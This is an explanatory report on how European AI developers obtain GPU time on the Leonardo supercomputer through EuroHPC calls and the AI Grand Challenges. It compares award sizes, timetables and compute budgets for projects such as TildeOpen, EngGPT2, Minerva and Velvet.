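# How AI developers get time on the Leonardo supercomputer through EuroHPC calls

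## Leonardo and the EuroHPC calls for AI computing time

Leonardo is a supercomputer at the Bologna Technopole in northern Italy. CINECA, a non-profit consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, hosts and runs it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that co-funds supercomputers in Europe, co-owns Leonardo and allocates the EU's share of its computing time through open calls for proposals. Research groups, public bodies and companies in the EU and many other countries can apply, and most successful applicants pay nothing.

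Training an AI model often takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) running at once for weeks. Few European startups or university groups own that much hardware. Since the end of 2023, EuroHPC JU has set aside part of its computing time for AI, at first under a single standing call and, since April 2025, under four. The call a developer falls under mostly determines what they can get from Leonardo and how soon.

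### The machine and the bodies behind it

EuroHPC JU was founded in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members sit on its board (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Policy*, 2025). EuroHPC JU buys supercomputers jointly with the host countries, and national centres called hosting entities run them day to day. Leonardo's hosting entity is CINECA, a consortium founded in 1969 whose 122 members include two ministries and 71 universities (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

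AI developers want time on Leonardo Booster, the GPU part of the machine. It has 3,456 nodes (servers), each with four Nvidia A100 GPUs, for a total of 13,824. A separate part has only ordinary processors and matters little for training. EuroHPC JU (2024) put the Booster's speed at over 240 petaflops, or 240 million billion operations a second, in its tender for an upgrade. That speed still placed Leonardo tenth in the world ranking as of June 2026. But the A100 is now an old chip. Two other EuroHPC machines, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany, use its successor, and the new Bologna machine will use the generation after that.

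The upgrade, called LISA, adds 166 servers designed for AI work from the start, with eight GPUs each (1,328 in total). EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025) scheduled deployment for the end of 2025, but LISA was not inaugurated until 11 June 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the first users. LISA entered the world ranking that autumn, as EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports.

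### Who controls the hours, and how to count them

The EuroHPC calls cover at most half of Leonardo's capacity. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives the JU's share as 35% of the capacity of its smaller (petascale) supercomputers and up to 50% of the larger "pre-exascale" ones, which include Leonardo. *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*, from the Czech national centre IT4Innovations, gives the same range. The rest of Leonardo's capacity is under national control, and applicants get access to it separately. Austria, for example, runs its own call for Booster time, open only to Austrian academic and research institutions. The University of Innsbruck's *LEONARDO Supercomputer* lists a cut-off on 8 June 2026 for projects starting on 1 July.

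The older calls and the scientific ones measure computing time in node hours, while the newer calls for companies use GPU hours. A node hour is one node used for one hour, and a GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour. A Booster node has four GPUs, so one node hour there equals four GPU hours. On LISA, which has eight GPUs per server, one node hour would equal eight GPU hours.

The Booster would yield about 30.3 million node hours, or 121 million GPU hours, if it ran nonstop for a year. EuroHPC JU could allocate at most half of that, about 60 million GPU hours a year. The real figure is lower because every machine has maintenance stops and idle periods.

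### The 2024 call, step by step

The first standing call for AI developers, the AI and Data-Intensive Applications access mode, dates from March 2024. An access mode is a category of call with its own eligibility rules, award sizes and timetable. According to the full call details, EuroHPC JU opened this one to companies of any size, startups, public-sector bodies and research organisations. The organisation had to be in an EU member state or in a country associated with one of the EU's research and digital programmes, and the project's leader needed an employment contract there that ran at least three months past the end of the award.

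Applicants filled in an online form and attached a project plan. The call was open all year, but EuroHPC JU gathered the applications at a cut-off date roughly every two months and then put them through the same sequence:

1. The peer-review office checked the paperwork. An out-of-date version of the project-plan template was enough for rejection, although the applicant could try again at a later cut-off.
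2. The hosting entity, CINECA in Leonardo's case, judged whether the project could technically run on its machine. A "no" at this point ended the application.
3. Two independent experts assessed the proposal on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the implementation. Scores ran from 0 to 5, with decimals. A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total.
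4. Proposals that passed received time in order of arrival, until the hours for that cut-off ran out.
5. The winners accepted the award online, which prompted CINECA to contact them and set up access.

A proposal needed at least 10 points out of 15, so three scores of 3 were not enough. Proposals below the threshold got nothing, even when hours were left over. Those that met it received time in order of arrival, regardless of score, so a proposal with 10 points would come ahead of a later one with 15. In the Extreme Scale mode, which serves the largest projects in any field, EuroHPC JU awards time by rank instead. Order of arrival is quicker to administer and easier for applicants to understand, but it meant that the 2024 call checked AI projects for quality without selecting the best ones.

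Applicants also could not choose how much to ask for, because each machine had a fixed award. On Leonardo Booster it was 50,000 node hours, or 200,000 GPU hours. The total available was 545,865 node hours, enough for ten full awards with 45,865 node hours left over. A team could use its award by running 23 GPUs continuously for a year or, more usefully for training, 256 GPUs for about a month. The whole Booster would use it up in fourteen and a half hours.

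Leonardo still supplied just over half of the node hours this call offered across six machines. LUMI, in Finland, had room for ten awards of 35,000 node hours and MareNostrum 5 for four of 32,000, while MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia and Vega in Slovenia could each take one project. The comparison is rough because node speeds differ between machines.

The 545,865 node hours appear to be for each cut-off rather than for the whole year. The call document does not say so outright, but it states that awards continue until the hours "for the specific cut-off" run out. With five cut-offs in 2024, that would make 2.7 million node hours over the year, about 18% of the EU's half of the Booster. This fits well with the 20% ceiling in force at the time.

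Winners had to file a final report within three months of finishing, and missing this deadline could bar everyone in the research group from future calls. They had to credit EuroHPC JU in publications and promise not to use the results for military purposes. They could not have the award enlarged afterwards.

The document is inconsistent about timing. It gives a maximum of one month from the cut-off to the start of access, but its timetable puts the decision for the 15 April cut-off in mid-May and the start of the award in June, at least six and a half weeks after the cut-off. The gap is the same for the June cut-off, with a decision in mid-July and a start in August. A team that just missed 15 April would have had to wait for the 14 June cut-off and could have started in August, three and a half months after it was ready to apply. This was fast for scientific supercomputing but slow for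 a startup, and EuroHPC JU's next set of rules put speed first.

### The access modes since April 2025

The old mode had its last working cut-off on 11 April 2025. Its page still has the status "open" and a placeholder deadline of 31 December 2033, which could mislead a newcomer (EuroHPC JU, 2025). EuroHPC JU opened three new modes for companies on 9 April 2025 and published a fourth, for science, on 11 April.

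The change came with the launch of the AI Factories, EU-backed centres that combine a supercomputer with support services for AI developers. CINECA coordinates the one in Bologna, IT4LIA, with Austrian and Slovenian partners. It has served small companies and startups since April 2025, mainly on Leonardo. The new access modes separate companies from researchers, then sort the companies by how much computing time they need. In the slide deck *AIF User Journey*, Stoehr described the new system's focus as speed and ease of access, with a wait of 2 to 10 days.

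Playground is for beginners. A company submits a short application explaining why its project is relevant. There is no competitive selection, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* mentions only an eligibility check and a technical check, with access within two working days. Fast Lane works similarly but is for companies with supercomputing experience. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets a limit of 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months. In both modes, the applicant picks one machine, and staff at the AI Factory linked to it help with the setup.

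Requests for more than 50,000 GPU hours go to Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Here experts do judge the proposals, but only on innovation and impact. The 2024 criteria also included the quality of the work plan. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* give two cut-off dates a month, so a company rarely waits more than a couple of weeks for the next one. The 2026 dates skip August, going from 31 July to 15 September, according to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories*, a funding directory's copy of the official page.

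Academics, public bodies and companies taking part in EU-funded research now use the AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects mode. It is the closest successor to the 2024 mode and keeps the two-monthly cut-offs, the three criteria and the first-come, first-served rule. Awards now last six months instead of twelve. EuroHPC JU (2025) again gives a maximum wait for access of one month after the cut-off.

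The table compares these modes with the old one and with the two general modes for large projects, Regular and Extreme Scale, which AI developers can also use. Most of the sizes come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a set of late-2025 slides by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC. EuroHPC JU's own material gives the same durations, decision times and 50,000 GPU-hour threshold.

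| Access mode | Intended for | Size of award | Duration | Cut-offs | Time to decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Data-Intensive (2024 to April 2025) | Companies, public sector, research | 50,000 node hours on Leonardo Booster (200,000 GPU hours) | 12 months | About every 2 months | Decision in 1 month, start after 6 to 7 weeks |
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU hours | 1 to 3 months | None | 2 working days |
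| Fast Lane | Companies with experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 1 to 3 months | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2,400,000 GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 a month | 10 working days |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Academia, public sector, companies in EU-funded research | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours (80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours at four GPUs a node) | 6 months | About every 2 months | 1 month |
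| Regular | All fields | 25,000 to 220,000 node hours on Leonardo Booster (100,000 to 880,000 GPU hours) | 12 months | 2 a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | All fields, very large projects | 100,000 to 3,000,000 node hours, depending on the machine | 12 months | 2 a year | Up to 6 months |

In 2024, every winner on Leonardo got the same 200,000 GPU hours, whether it wanted to test an idea or train a model from scratch. Companies can now arrange a small test in two days, and a big project can get up to 2.4 million GPU hours, twelve times the old award. That maximum would come to 600,000 Booster node hours, which is more than Leonardo's entire pool in the 2024 call document, and would keep about 274 GPUs running for a year.

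The ceiling is the top of a range that covers every machine, and it has changed since. Granted's copy of the 2026 page mentions a maximum of more than 4.6 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5. Each machine also has a monthly limit for this mode, so a company requesting a lot of time has to spread its project over enough months to stay under that limit. A large award therefore doesn't guarantee many GPUs at once, and the number available at once determines how fast a big model trains.

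Researchers gained less, because a university group that needs more than AI for Science offers has to apply to Regular or Extreme Scale, where the wait is much longer. In 2026 the Extreme Scale cut-offs fall on 4 May and 19 October, for awards that start on 1 October 2026 and 1 April 2027. A group that was ready in mid-May 2026 would miss the first cut-off and start almost eleven months later. The Regular pool on Leonardo is also small, at 342,092 node hours according to the Czech slides, and a single award of the maximum size would take nearly two thirds of it. Groups can prepare through two smaller modes, Benchmark and Development, which offer at most a few thousand node hours. Applicants to these get an answer two weeks after a monthly cut-off.

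EuroHPC JU lets some applicants skip the evaluation and gives them priority. In the industry track, these are startups that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for young technology companies. In AI for Science, they are EU-funded research projects. The prize competitions, which offer much larger blocks of time to very few winners, run separately from all these modes.

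According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, the industry modes are free for AI startups and other small and medium-sized AI companies, while other companies can buy time on a pay-per-use basis. The FAQs list 44 places whose organisations may apply for the older EuroHPC machines, including non-EU countries such as Britain, Switzerland, Israel and Ukraine.

### How much of the EU's time goes to AI

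The limits on AI's share of computing time have risen along with the number of access modes. The access policy of December 2023 allowed the AI mode up to 20% of a year's time on machines with AI chips, according to *Compute for Good*, a policy report. By June 2025, EuroHPC JU was reserving up to 30% of its share for industrial innovation and up to another 25% for AI for Science. With a combined limit of 55%, AI can now in principle take more of the EU's time than all the traditional uses of supercomputers, such as climate models and simulations of materials.

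If the same proportions held on Leonardo, and if the EU's share there is the full 50%, these calls could give AI projects a little over a quarter of the Booster, or at most 33 million GPU hours a year. Both conditions are uncertain. EuroHPC JU states the percentages for its share as a whole, and the split can vary between machines. The percentages are also upper limits, so AI projects may receive less.

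### Whether Leonardo is open to applicants

As of 3 December 2026, EuroHPC JU's page for AI for Science lists Leonardo as one of four systems open to applicants, with LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. The page has no notice that Leonardo is unavailable, only a general warning that high demand may limit the availability of some systems, in which case applicants should choose another. The next cut-off is 11 December 2026.

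In 2026, MareNostrum and the GPU part of LUMI were closed to new awards because of "exceptionally high demand", according to an update on Granted's copy of the Large Scale page. Leonardo, which has older chips, was not listed as closed and remained open to companies seeking a large award.

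## The Large AI Grand Challenge and its 2026 successor

The Large AI Grand Challenge, sometimes called the "Large Scale AI Grand Challenge", let AI companies compete for supercomputer time before the first standing call for AI developers opened in March 2024. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, held it with the European Commission and EuroHPC JU. It was open from 16 November 2023 to 13 February 2024. Up to four winners would each get €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on either Leonardo or LUMI, ten times as many hours as the fixed award on Leonardo under the standing call.

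At least one winner built a model of the size the competition asked for, but it did so on LUMI. The only winner confirmed to have used Leonardo released a model about an eighth of that size. A second competition, in 2026, offered a larger prize to a single winner, whose model should come out in 2027.

### What the first competition asked for

AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge* limited entry to small and medium-sized companies in the EU with experience of large AI models. Each company had to apply alone rather than in a consortium, and its project had to be purely civilian.

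A company could submit one proposal for LUMI and another for Leonardo, and up to two prizes were available on each machine. AI-BOOST did not allow a company to win on both machines, although CINECA's *LARGE AI GRAND CHALLENGE* advertised "a chance to win in both categories".

Entrants had to propose a language model with at least 30 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns during training. They had to train it from scratch rather than adapt someone else's model. According to CINECA, the plan also had to follow "optimal scaling laws", formulas for how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Winners would have 12 months to use their computing hours.

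### What a 30-billion-parameter model costs

The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training: about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

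A widely used scaling rule at the time was 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 600 billion tokens for a model of the minimum size. The total is 6 × 30 billion × 600 billion, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Each of Leonardo's A100 chips can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format common in AI training. Real training runs reach only a share of that, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). A run of the minimum size would take about 240,000 GPU hours at 40% MFU, which is a good result, and about 460,000 at 21%. The prize was therefore enough for four to eight such runs.

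But developers often train on far more text than the scaling rule suggests, because this improves a model without increasing the computing power needed to run it. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company and one of the winners, trained its 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.5 million GPU hours on 768 of LUMI's AMD MI250X chips, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026).

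By the formula above, Tilde's run took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the minimum. If a GPU hour here means an hour on a whole MI250X, the run reached about 18% of the chips' peak speed. On Leonardo, the same run would have taken about 820,000 GPU hours at 40% MFU or 1.6 million at 21%. The prize was enough for one serious training run and some tests, but a team that had to restart halfway through could have run out of hours.

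### Who won, and on which machine

AI-BOOST received 94 proposals. According to The Next Web's *EU awards €1M and 8 million supercomputing hours to 4 AI startups* (2024), the organisers announced four winners on 26 June 2024:

- Lingua Custodia (France), which made language software for the finance sector
- Textgain (Belgium), which analyses text and planned to focus on hate speech
- Tilde (Latvia), which wanted to improve AI for Baltic and Slavic languages
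- Unbabel (Portugal), a translation company aiming to cover all 24 official EU languages

EuroHPC JU then allocated extra time to the fifth-ranked proposal, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* lists its award as funding plus 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. That is far fewer hours than the winners on Leonardo received, but MareNostrum's newer chips are, on paper, about three times as fast, so Multiverse may have received slightly more computing.

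CORDIS and LUMI reported the result without saying which machine each of the four main winners received time on. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* confirms that Lingua Custodia received time on Leonardo. Tilde received time on LUMI, according to Slator's *European Commission announces Tilde as a winner*. Each machine had at most two prizes, so the second Leonardo prize must have gone to either Textgain or Unbabel, but it is unclear which.

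### What the winners built

The winners had to develop a model with at least 30 billion parameters. They then had to either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The table lists the largest relevant model known from each company.

| Company | Machine for the prize | Largest relevant model | Licence | At least 30 billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
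| Tilde | LUMI | TildeOpen, 30.7 billion parameters (September 2025) | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
| Lingua Custodia (later Dragon LLM) | Leonardo | Olala mini, 7 billion (November 2026), trained on other machines | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Unbabel | LUMI or Leonardo | EuroLLM-22B, 22 billion, link to the prize unclear | Free to use | No |
| Textgain | LUMI or Leonardo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Multiverse Computing | MareNostrum 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

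Tilde's project came closest to going to plan, but its main training run didn't start until 15 March 2025, almost nine months after the award (Tilde 2025). The run was halfway through by 12 May, later than Tilde had expected, which it blamed on bug fixes and "waiting for GPU allocations". The run was complete by 16 July. It took about four months, whereas 1.5 million GPU hours would take 81 days with all 768 GPUs working nonstop.

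Tilde (2025) released the model that September. The licence on the Tilde model page also allows commercial use, which the competition did not require. By then the company had received another 140,000 GPU hours on LUMI and 1.2 million on JUPITER to adapt the model for tasks such as translation and business search.

AI-BOOST had hoped for models that would outperform the state of the art on some relevant tasks. TildeOpen did so only within its specialty. Bergmanis and colleagues compared it with three other multilingual models, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. TildeOpen scored 99.0% on a grammar test covering many languages, against 95.7% for Gemma 2. Professional editors found fewer than one mistake per 100 words in its Latvian, against almost ten in Gemma 2's. But on a translated test of general knowledge, Gemma 2 scored 69.3% and TildeOpen 59.9%. The comparison left out models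 that had learned from much larger ones, and Gemma 2 was more than a year old when TildeOpen came out.

Lingua Custodia, which renamed itself Dragon LLM, designed a new architecture, also called Dragon, meant to run on ordinary servers and handle long texts efficiently. The first model has 3.6 billion parameters. Dragon LLM's *Dragon 3B Base alpha* reports that the model was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and matched two models of similar size trained on three to five times as much data.

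That run would need about 170,000 to 320,000 A100 hours, at most a sixth of the prize, even if all of it took place on Leonardo, and Dragon LLM also used JUPITER. Designing an architecture takes many trial runs, which could account for much of the remaining time, but the company has not given a breakdown. The model's small size does not seem to be due to a shortage of computing time. Small models suit the company's customers, who are in regulated industries and often want to run AI on their own hardware.

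A larger model followed after a change of owner. OVHcloud (2026), a French cloud provider, announced on 25 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Dragon LLM. In November it launched Olala mini, which LeMagIT's *avec Olala, OVH se prépare à se jeter dans le grand bain* (2026) describes as OVH's first language model and Dragon LLM's last. Olala mini is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Goodtech's *OVHcloud lance Olala mini 7A1B* (2026) gives its size as 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active.

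Leonardo seems to have had no part in Olala, OVHcloud's LLM. Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM* reports that Olala received public support in the form of €7 million worth of computing hours on JUPITER, MeluXina and the French machine Jean Zay.

Unbabel is one of the organisations behind EuroLLM, a family of open models for European languages. The largest, EuroLLM-22B, has 22 billion parameters, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. That is below the minimum, and it is unclear whether any of the prize hours were used for the model.

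EuroLLM also received Leonardo time through a standing call. Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) announced a joint award to the two projects of 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo under the new Large Scale access mode. The award came less than a year after the competition and was one and a half times as large as the competition prize.

The competition's results are therefore mixed, and weaker for Leonardo than for LUMI. One company met the minimum and released its model on generous terms. Dragon LLM did useful work on a much smaller scale, and it is unclear whether AI-BOOST formally excused it from the minimum.

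### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission launched the second competition on 13 February 2026, again through AI-BOOST and with EuroHPC JU. The goal this time was one model with at least 400 billion parameters, more than 13 times the earlier minimum.

| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Single small or medium-sized companies in the EU | EU-controlled companies, alone or leading a consortium |
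| Experience required | Work on large-scale AI models | Models with over 100 billion parameters |
| Minimum size of model | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Winners | Four, plus a fifth on MareNostrum 5 | One |
| Computing time | 2 million GPU hours for each main winner | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |
| Cash | €250,000 for each main winner | None listed |
| Launch to award | A little over 7 months | A little over 4 months |
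| Deadline to award | 134 days | 67 days |

The new rules opened the competition to large companies and let academic partners join, but the experience requirement must have excluded most European AI startups. The 2024 winners, whose models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, would have struggled to qualify as leaders. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) also lists expertise in all the official EU languages among the conditions.

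CINECA's notice gave May 2026 as the date for the results, but they came on 19 June. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a group led by Domyn, an AI company founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius. Domyn's partners are two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation.

Domyn had the required experience. *400 Billion Parameter Model*, from heise online, lists two of its earlier models, Colosseum with 355 billion parameters and Domyn-Large with 263 billion. Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that the company's investors include G42 of Abu Dhabi. The rules required EU control, which does not rule out foreign shareholders.

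### How much EUROPA won, and where it will train

The prize is hard to express in GPU hours because EuroHPC's machines have different chips and the announcements do not make clear whether the 2.5% applies to the machines' full capacity or only to the EU's share. If it applies to full capacity, 2.5% of Leonardo Booster for a year would be about 3 million GPU hours. The same share of JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips, would be about 5.3 million hours, and each of those chips is, by its specifications, about three times as fast as an A100. These two machines alone would give EUROPA around ten times the computing of one Leonardo prize from 2024, or around five times if only the EU's half counts.

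All of these figures are upper estimates, because the award is for "up to" 2.5%. They also give little indication of what can be trained in that time. EuroHPC JU (2026) encouraged entrants to use mixture-of-experts designs, for which the training formula uses active parameters instead of total parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters could therefore need far less compute to train than a dense model of the same size, depending on how many parameters are active.

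Neither the Commission nor Domyn has publicly named the machines that EUROPA will use. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) mentions only "one or more AI-optimised EuroHPC supercomputers". In its notice, CINECA promises access to Europe's exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion operations a second. Leonardo, unlike JUPITER, is not an exascale machine. It could still take part, but nothing published so far confirms this. Domyn is also building its own supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026), so it may not have to rely on the prize alone.

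In June 2026 Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised to release the model within a year, with everything needed to reproduce it. Sharka argued that Europe already has enough computing power to train a frontier model, because training takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Domyn also planned to collect training data from governments and other institutions, and Sharka expected the first agreements within weeks.

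By the end of October, the plan was for a model with about 500 billion parameters, to be released in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). On 20 October, Domyn had released Domyn Edge, a model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. By the training formula, that took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as TildeOpen, which has more than seven times as many parameters. Domyn Edge would have failed the size test of both competitions, but training it took nearly three times as much computing as the smallest model that could have passed the first.

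## AI projects awarded time on Leonardo

Few of the AI projects on Leonardo came through the prize competitions. Among the 2024 winners, only Dragon LLM is known to have used the machine. Other developers got their time through the standing calls or by working directly with CINECA. For each of its awards, EuroHPC JU publishes a short page listing the project's aims, the machine, the amount of time and the period. Most of these pages describe what a team planned to build, so they are weaker evidence of what it actually built.

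The best-documented project is EngGPT2, a language model from the Italian IT company Engineering Ingegneria Informatica. The company has published how many GPU hours each phase of training took, which few developers do.

### What it took to train EngGPT2

EngGPT2 is a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters. Each of its 24 layers has 64 "experts", or small sub-networks, and eight of them process each token, so only about 3 billion parameters are active per token. By the usual training formula, it needs about a fifth of the computing that a dense 16-billion-parameter model would need to train on the same text.

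Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report in *EngGPT2* that training the model on 2.5 trillion tokens took about 250,000 A100 hours. They estimate the cost at €500,000, assuming €2 per GPU hour. The training used a quarter more GPU time than the fixed award on Leonardo in 2024. The whole Booster could have done the work in about 18 hours.

| Phase | GPUs | Duration | GPU hours | Average MFU |
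|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 256, then 512 | 23 days | 235,000 | 21% |
| Adaptation to long texts | Up to 512 | 20 hours | 2,000 | 14% |
| Mid-training (step-by-step reasoning) | 64 | 7 days | 12,000 | 8% |
| Post-training (following instructions) | 16 to 128 | 10 days | 4,000 | Below 10% |

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, took more than 90% of the hours. The team started with 600 billion tokens on 256 GPUs, partly to test its software and to have an early model for rehearsing the later phases. It then moved to 512 GPUs, just under 4% of the Booster, for another 1.5 trillion tokens. The last 400 billion tokens contained more mathematics and code.

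Utilisation averaged 21% in pre-training and peaked at 31%. At 40%, the same computing would have taken about 123,000 GPU hours. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently because the GPUs must constantly send tokens to whichever GPUs hold the right experts. The team limited this traffic by keeping the experts mostly within the four GPUs of one node. With this arrangement, utilisation fell only slightly when the number of GPUs doubled, from 22.6% on 256 GPUs to 20.2% on 512 in the next stage.

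The figure of 2,000 GPU hours for long texts looks too low, because 512 GPUs running for 20 hours would use over 10,000. Either far fewer GPUs were running for most of that time or the 2,000 are node hours. The team used only about half of the planned data in this phase, for lack of time and money, and acknowledges that the model is still weak on long documents.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues estimate the total compute at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They multiplied the hours in each phase by the A100's peak speed and by the measured share of that speed the GPUs reached. For pre-training, they estimate 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the usual formula with 3 billion active parameters gives 4.5 × 10^22. These two figures are reasonably close, given that the formula leaves out some of the computation and the parameter count is rounded.

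Engineering released the model in March 2026. Engineering's *IS-IA* (2026) promotes it as "sovereign" AI that is open and publicly available. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights but cannot use them commercially. Tilde's model has no such restriction.

The model is also less Italian than the marketing suggests. Engineering says about 25% of the training text is Italian, but the datasets labelled as Italian in the paper add up to about 19%. A mixed set of European languages may also contain some Italian text. Engineering pre-trained the model from scratch, but much of the later training material consists of answers from Chinese and American models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

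### Whether EngGPT2 was trained on Leonardo

Engineering's model was very probably trained on Leonardo, but the company's paper does not name the machine. Ciarfaglia and colleagues mention only a supercomputer with four A100s per node, which fits Leonardo's Booster partition. They acknowledge AVANT, a project with EU recovery funding, but not Leonardo or a EuroHPC award. CINECA's *Acknowledgements in publications* requires users to acknowledge CINECA and their award in every published paper, so the omission is odd if the model was trained on Leonardo.

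Other evidence suggests that EngGPT2 was trained on Leonardo. Engineering (2025) announced in February that it was already training a new EngGPT from scratch on CINECA's computers. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* lists an award to Engineering of 300,000 "node hours" on Leonardo Booster for two months from October 2025. The project aimed to build a medium-sized mixture-of-experts model with a focus on Italian. Its leader is Salvatore Cipolla, and an S. Cipolla is among the EngGPT2 authors.

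The award page also mentions earlier large experiments on Leonardo, an allocation that was about to run out and a plan to continue on MareNostrum 5. EngGPT2 doesn't seem to have been part of that move, because MareNostrum has newer H100 chips and all the training in the paper used A100s. The four phases add up to about six weeks, which would fit within the two-month award. The October award is therefore the most likely source of the computing time, although the earlier allocation may have covered some of it.

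### Minerva

Sapienza NLP, a research group at Sapienza University of Rome, built the first models in the Minerva family of language models on Leonardo with CINECA. The group's leader, Roberto Navigli, presented a version with 7 billion parameters in November 2024, according to ANSA's *New version of Italian response to ChatGPT presented* (2024). A national AI research programme with EU recovery funding paid for the work.

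Most earlier "Italian" models were adaptations of foreign ones trained on very little Italian. According to Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, only 0.11% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 was Italian. That is about 2.2 billion tokens. The largest Minerva model was trained on 1.14 trillion Italian tokens, as many English tokens and 200 billion tokens of code. By the training formula, its training took about 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as EngGPT2's. The two models were trained on about the same amount of text, but Minerva is dense, so it uses all 7 billion parameters for every token.

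For the next generation, EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* lists 7,000,000 "node hours" on the Booster over 12 months from June 2025. The plans include:

- more Italian books and technical works, in cooperation with publishers
- documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, up from about 4,000 in the 7-billion-parameter model
- images and audio as well as text
- a mixture-of-experts design
- better logical reasoning and programming

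It is unclear who leads Minerva 2 or whether the project has released a model. The project description refers to "the company", so the applicant may have been a business rather than the university.

### Velvet

Velvet is a family of models from Almawave, an Italian AI company. Almawave trained the existing models on Leonardo, including one with 14 billion parameters that came out in January 2025. EuroHPC JU's *Velvet* lists a further 4,000,000 "node hours" on the Booster over three months from June 2025. The new models were to use a mixture of experts and handle more than text. Almawave also planned to support all European languages and, to appeal to the African market, some African ones. It is unclear whether Almawave has released any models from this award.

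### The Commission's translation model

The European Commission's translation department received 50,000 node hours on the Booster from July 2024 to July 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. This was the fixed amount under the 2024 call.

The department wanted to continue training Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 47 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, on texts from Euramis, the EU institutions' translation database. Euramis holds over 100 billion tokens of professional translations of laws, policy papers and administrative documents. These texts are valuable for smaller EU languages because good web text in those languages is scarce, and they raise no copyright problems.

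The main technical risk was catastrophic forgetting, where a model that learns new languages tends to lose some of its ability in the old ones. The team planned to counter this with replay, mixing some material like the earlier training data into the new data.

The award looks generous for this job. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so one pass through 100 billion tokens would require about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. At EngGPT2's utilisation, that would take about 33,000 GPU hours, a sixth of the award. The department expected much higher utilisation, having reported over 80% in an earlier test project on Leonardo. That would be nearly four times EngGPT2's average and double the 40% the department attributed to global technology companies. The award page has no details of how the team measured utilisation, and a short test may not predict the efficiency of a long run on many nodes.

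The department intended to use the model in the Commission's AI services and share it with others under the Commission's open-source policy. It is unclear whether it has done so.

### Node hours or GPU hours?

EuroHPC JU labels the amounts on all four award pages as node hours, but the label is almost certainly wrong for the three awards from 2025. The table shows the share of the Booster each project would use over its award period under either reading.

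| Project | Amount listed | Period | Share of Booster if node hours | Share of Booster if GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 2 | 7,000,000 | 12 months | 23% | 6% |
| Velvet | 4,000,000 | 3 months | 53% | 13% |
| Engineering | 300,000 | 2 months | 6% | 1.5% |
| Commission's translation department | 50,000 | 12 months | 0.2% | 0.04% |

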